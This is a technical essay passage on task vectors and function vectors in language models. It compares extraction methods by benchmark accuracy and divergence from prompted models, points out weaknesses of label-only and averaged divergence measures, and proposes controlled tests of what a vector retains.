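$$d_{\mathrm{NTP}} \le C_1 C_2 \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_x\,\|h_Z(x) - h_0(x) - v(x)\|^2}$$

where $C_1$ limits how much the model's output matrix can stretch a state and $C_2$ limits how fast the log-probabilities can change with the scores. A small error therefore guarantees a small divergence. The reverse doesn't hold, since a large error may lie in directions that have no effect on the labels.

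These are the average accuracies over eight classification benchmarks. The second column gives the best of the four older methods, with I2CL at its default strength:

| Model | Zero-shot | Best older method | Linear Task Vector | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.2% | 69.8% | 77.6% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 69.7% | 76.0% | 79.6% | 85.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 60.4% | 68.3% | 71.2% | 75.9% |
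| Llama 2 13B | 59.2% | 70.2% | 79.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 70.8% | 75.5% | 82.7% |

Kwon and colleagues give the improvement as 9.2%, but this is the largest lead, found in Llama 2 13B. The leads in the other four models range from 2.9 to 7.9 points, and the average over all five is 5.7. When they tuned I2CL's strengths on correct answers, it was more accurate than the Linear Task Vector in both Llama 2 models. In Llama 2 7B, it even beat the prompt, at 77.3%. They published only accuracies for that comparison, so it isn't clear which method's predictions were closer to the prompted model's.

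In Llama 3.1 8B, where divergences were compared, the Linear Task Vector had the lowest divergence from the full prompt on all eight benchmarks. Its average was 0.147, which is still far from an exact match. In a task with two labels, that is about the same as lowering a label's probability from 90% to 67% on every query.

The results are weaker for longer outputs. Kwon and colleagues extended the method to French translation, summarization and the GSM8K word problems. Even with the best of four variants for each task, it kept 23 to 29% of the gain from the demonstrations. When they added the vector only before the first token, accuracy on GSM8K was slightly below the zero-shot score.

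### What the measure misses

The rescaling discards the probability of every token that isn't a label. Suppose the prompted model gives "positive" 54%, "negative" 6% and all other tokens together 40%, while the model with the vector gives them 0.9%, 0.1% and 99%. After rescaling, both distributions are 90% and 10%, so the divergence is zero even though the model with the vector would hardly ever write a label.

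The divergence over the whole vocabulary splits into three parts:

$$D_{\text{all}} = D(m \,\|\, m') + m\,D_{\text{labels}} + (1 - m)\,D_{\text{other}}$$

Here $m$ is the total probability of the labels with the prompt and $m'$ the total with the vector. The first term compares how the prompt and the vector split probability between "some label" and "anything else", and the last compares their distributions over the other tokens. Kwon and colleagues measure only $D_{\text{labels}}$. In the example, the first term alone is 2.1. The difference in totals doesn't matter if a program reads only the label probabilities, but it does if the model has to write the answer itself.

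Averaging over queries causes a different problem. If 95% of queries have a divergence of 0.01 and 5% have a divergence of 2, the average is

$$0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 2 \approx 0.11$$

This average is lower than the Linear Task Vector's in Llama 3.1 8B, so the vector would look good by current standards. But a divergence of 2 results when the prompted model gives a label 90% probability and the vector gives it about 8%, so the vector would be wrong about every exception. A vector that lowered the probability from 90% to 70% on every query would have nearly the same average divergence (0.12) without changing any answers.

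Reporting the divergence separately for each group of queries shows the difference. This requires choosing the groups beforehand and adding queries for the rare ones, because a random test set of 500 would contain only about 25 from a group that makes up 5% of queries. Sorting the queries by divergence and reading those with the highest values helps find exceptions that nobody thought of.

Average accuracy can even hide a failure on most of the test. *The Imposters Among Us* (2026), a forum post about function vectors in Llama 3.2 3B, describes twelve tasks in which the model moves a month forward by a fixed number of months, from 0 to 11. When the demonstrations used only the months from September to December, the prompted model still got at least 54% right on every task. The vectors from these prompts worked by the usual standards, since they raised average zero-shot accuracy from 8% to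 26%, and vectors from separate halves of the prompts were almost identical. But with the vectors, the model nearly always gave a month next to the one in the query, whatever the shift. This is right or nearly right for shifts of 0, 1 and 11 months, which raised the average.

The post scores vectors by taking the share of answers that match the intended rule and subtracting the share that match the rival rule, leaving out the three shifts on which the two rules are hard to tell apart. The score runs from +1, when every answer follows the intended rule, to −1, when every answer follows the rival rule. Vectors from demonstrations with all twelve months scored +0.35, and those from the last four months scored −0.94. The post tested only one model and one family of tasks, but the model succeeded when given the full prompt, which shows that it had learned the right rule and that extraction or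 injection lost it.

A third weakness is that a vector scores highly for copying the prompted model's misreading. Kwon and colleagues fitted vectors for Qwen2.5 7B to the predictions of the prompted 72-billion-parameter version, using 10 demonstrations for most tasks. The small model's average accuracy rose from 73.6% to 80.0%. However, on a benchmark that sorts questions by the type of answer they need, the large model did worse with demonstrations than the small one (75% against 87%), and the transferred vectors lowered the small model's accuracy from 84% to 71%. The vectors seem to have passed on the large model's weakness on this benchmark as well as its strengths on others.

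The measure also needs a baseline, because even a vector of zeros will have a very low divergence if the demonstrations barely change the model's predictions. Dividing the vector's divergence by that of the zero-shot model gives the share of the demonstrations' effect that the vector does not reproduce.

### Is the recipe at fault, or the single vector?

A high divergence can mean that the extraction method was poor or that no single vector could have done better. Kwon and colleagues compared their linear method with using the average change caused by the demonstrations as one fixed vector for all queries. In Llama 3.1 8B, the fixed vector scored 55.7%, below the zero-shot score, with a divergence of 0.694. Replacing $W$ with a small neural network gave a score of 77.7% and a divergence of 0.132. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the vector has to depend on the query.

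A fixed vector added at the final layer changes a given label's score by the same amount on every query, because no later layer can process it. It can make the model output "positive" more often, but it can't help the model identify which reviews are positive. A fixed vector added in the middle of the network doesn't have this limitation, because later layers combine it with the query. Hendel and colleagues' task vectors, injected at an earlier layer, scored 70.8% on the same benchmarks.

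Yang, Cho and colleagues tested how much a single vector can do at that depth by training one. They added it to the last position at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B and adjusted its 4,096 numbers to make the model give the right answers. On three one-word tasks and four classification tasks, the trained vector averaged 83.5% accuracy, compared with 37.8% for a task vector at the same layer, 37.3% for a function vector and just under 80% for the full prompt. So on these tasks, a single vector can match the prompt's average accuracy, and much of the shortfall of task and function vectors comes from how they are extracted.

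Some of that gain may come from the form of the answer. A vector trained on one true-or-false task reached 46% accuracy on another task with the same two labels, but only 0 to 1.3% on five tasks with other labels. Since guessing between two labels gives about 50%, the vector may have carried little more than "answer true or false" to the new task. The label-only divergence would not measure this effect, although a model can't get any answers right unless it uses the task's labels.

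Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, also trained on correct answers but stayed closer to the original recipe. They kept the average head outputs of Todd and colleagues and trained only the weight of each head. In GPT-J, that comes to 448 weights. The vector for layer $\ell$ is

$$v_\ell = \sum_j \omega_{\ell j}\,\bar a_{\ell j}$$

where $\omega_{\ell j}$ is the trained weight. In the usual function vector, ten heads have a weight of 1 and all others have a weight of 0.

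| Task (GPT-J, zero-shot prompt) | Function vector | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 35% | 54% |
| English to French | 23% | 54% |
| Product to company | 29% | 66% |
| Person to occupation | 4% | 36% |
| Sentiment of a sentence | 0% | 11% |
| Find the place name | 38% | 27% |

The trained weights did better on 14 of 15 tasks, so the average outputs contain a good deal of information that an equal sum of ten heads doesn't use. But the method also injects a vector at every layer instead of one, and the published results don't separate the effects of the two changes.

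Saglam and colleagues also measured a divergence that is easy to confuse with $d_{\mathrm{NTP}}$. For small models trained on regression problems, they compared the overall distribution of final hidden states across many problems with that of a model that solved the problems well. The trained vectors brought the two distributions much closer together. Two models can have the same overall distribution and still give different answers to each problem, so this comparison doesn't test whether the vector is faithful on individual queries.

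In *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026) separately varied which heads they used and where they injected the vector. They built their vectors from written instructions instead of demonstrations, but otherwise used the same method, with 20 heads. They tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

They chose the heads by tracing each correct answer backwards through the network and scoring every head by how much the answer depended on its attention to the words that define the task, such as "country" in "Predict the country of the capital city". This takes one forward and one backward pass per prompt and was on average about 500 times as fast as the method of Todd and colleagues, which needs a separate run for every head. It raised accuracy by up to 19.4 points, with the greatest gains on tasks such as translation and capitalisation, which heads chosen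 in the ordinary way could hardly reproduce in the smallest model.

When Pham and colleagues chose separate heads for each task, the advantage disappeared. Evidently, the old scoring method could find the right heads for a single task, and the loss came from making all tasks share one set of heads.

When injecting, they added each head's average output at the layer it came from instead of adding the sum at one layer. This raised accuracy in every model, by up to 15.6 points. Todd and colleagues had found that the same change helped on the past-tense task but hurt on the French one, so it may not suit every task. The method also no longer uses a single vector, though the change adds no new information.

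"Faithful" in the title refers to accuracy. Pham and colleagues compared outputs with an answer key and didn't check whether the instructed model would have given the same output. An answer they marked wrong may be the one the instructed model gives, in which case the vector has lost nothing. In their error analysis, one model using their best method got 41 antonyms wrong, but 17 of these answers were synonyms of the expected word, such as "bad" instead of "evil" for "goodness", and another nine were beginnings of plausible opposites, such as "un".

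A more direct test would train one fixed vector to match the prompted model's probabilities and then measure the remaining divergence. If the divergence were small for every group of queries, the ordinary recipes would be losing something that a single vector can hold. If it stayed large for exceptions however long the training ran, the use of a single vector would be the more likely cause. Peng and colleagues trained vectors on this kind of target in 2024 for questions about images, but they used a separate vector and strength for each layer.

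### Testing one vector

Suppose someone has extracted a vector from the demonstrations that leave animal names in English and translate everything else into French. To find out what the vector kept, they would run the model on new words with the demonstrations, with the vector, and with neither. They should choose the injection layer and strength on a separate set of words. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tries at least eight strengths at every layer and reports the best accuracy, which is likely to be a little too high because it is the maximum over so many settings.

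The first step is to compare the vector's predictions with the prompted model's over the whole vocabulary, separately for animals and for other words. If the divergence is low for "bread" and high for "horse", the vector has lost the exception for animals. If it is high for both, the extraction or injection has failed more generally. This step only works if the prompted model leaves "horse" in English. If it writes "cheval", the model lost the exception when it read the demonstrations.

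The next step is to test the same vector in prompts with a different layout. *Steerable but Not Decodable* extracts a vector from one template and tests it in another, for 56 ordered pairs of templates per task. The demonstrations also have to be put into the new layout to give a new baseline. If the model still does well with the demonstrations but not with the vector, the vector depends on the format of its source. This failure is common, since function vectors for the same concept can be nearly orthogonal when they come from different formats.

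To test whether the vector reflects a particular example, one can change "dog → dog" to "dog → chien" and extract the vector again, keeping everything else the same, including any dummy query. One can then compare how much the vector's predictions change with how much the prompted model's do. If the prompted model's probability of leaving "horse" in English falls from 85% to 20%, but the vector's falls only from 12% to 10%, the vector captured little of the example's effect. An example can also influence the vector's predictions more than the prompted model's, because examples have unequal weights in the vector, as Wang and colleagues found.

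Testing a mismatched vector shows how much of the effect would come from any similar vector. Here the best choice is a vector from demonstrations that translate everything, including animals. If it matches the prompted model just as well on animals, the original vector contains nothing specific to the exception. The same control showed that another user's vector gives much of the benefit of a user's own. A vector of random numbers is a poor substitute for a mismatched one. In *The Imposters Among Us*, thresholds based on random data were about 150 times too low in two cases and 100 times too high in another, compared with thresholds from real vectors with shuffled labels.

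None of these steps can show whether the model misunderstood the demonstrations. To check that, the person who wrote them has to write the correct answers to some new queries, preferably before seeing any of the model's answers. Suppose they meant to leave only pets in English and wanted "horse" translated. If the prompted model leaves "horse" in English, a perfectly faithful vector will too, and the demonstrator needs to add "horse → cheval" to the examples.
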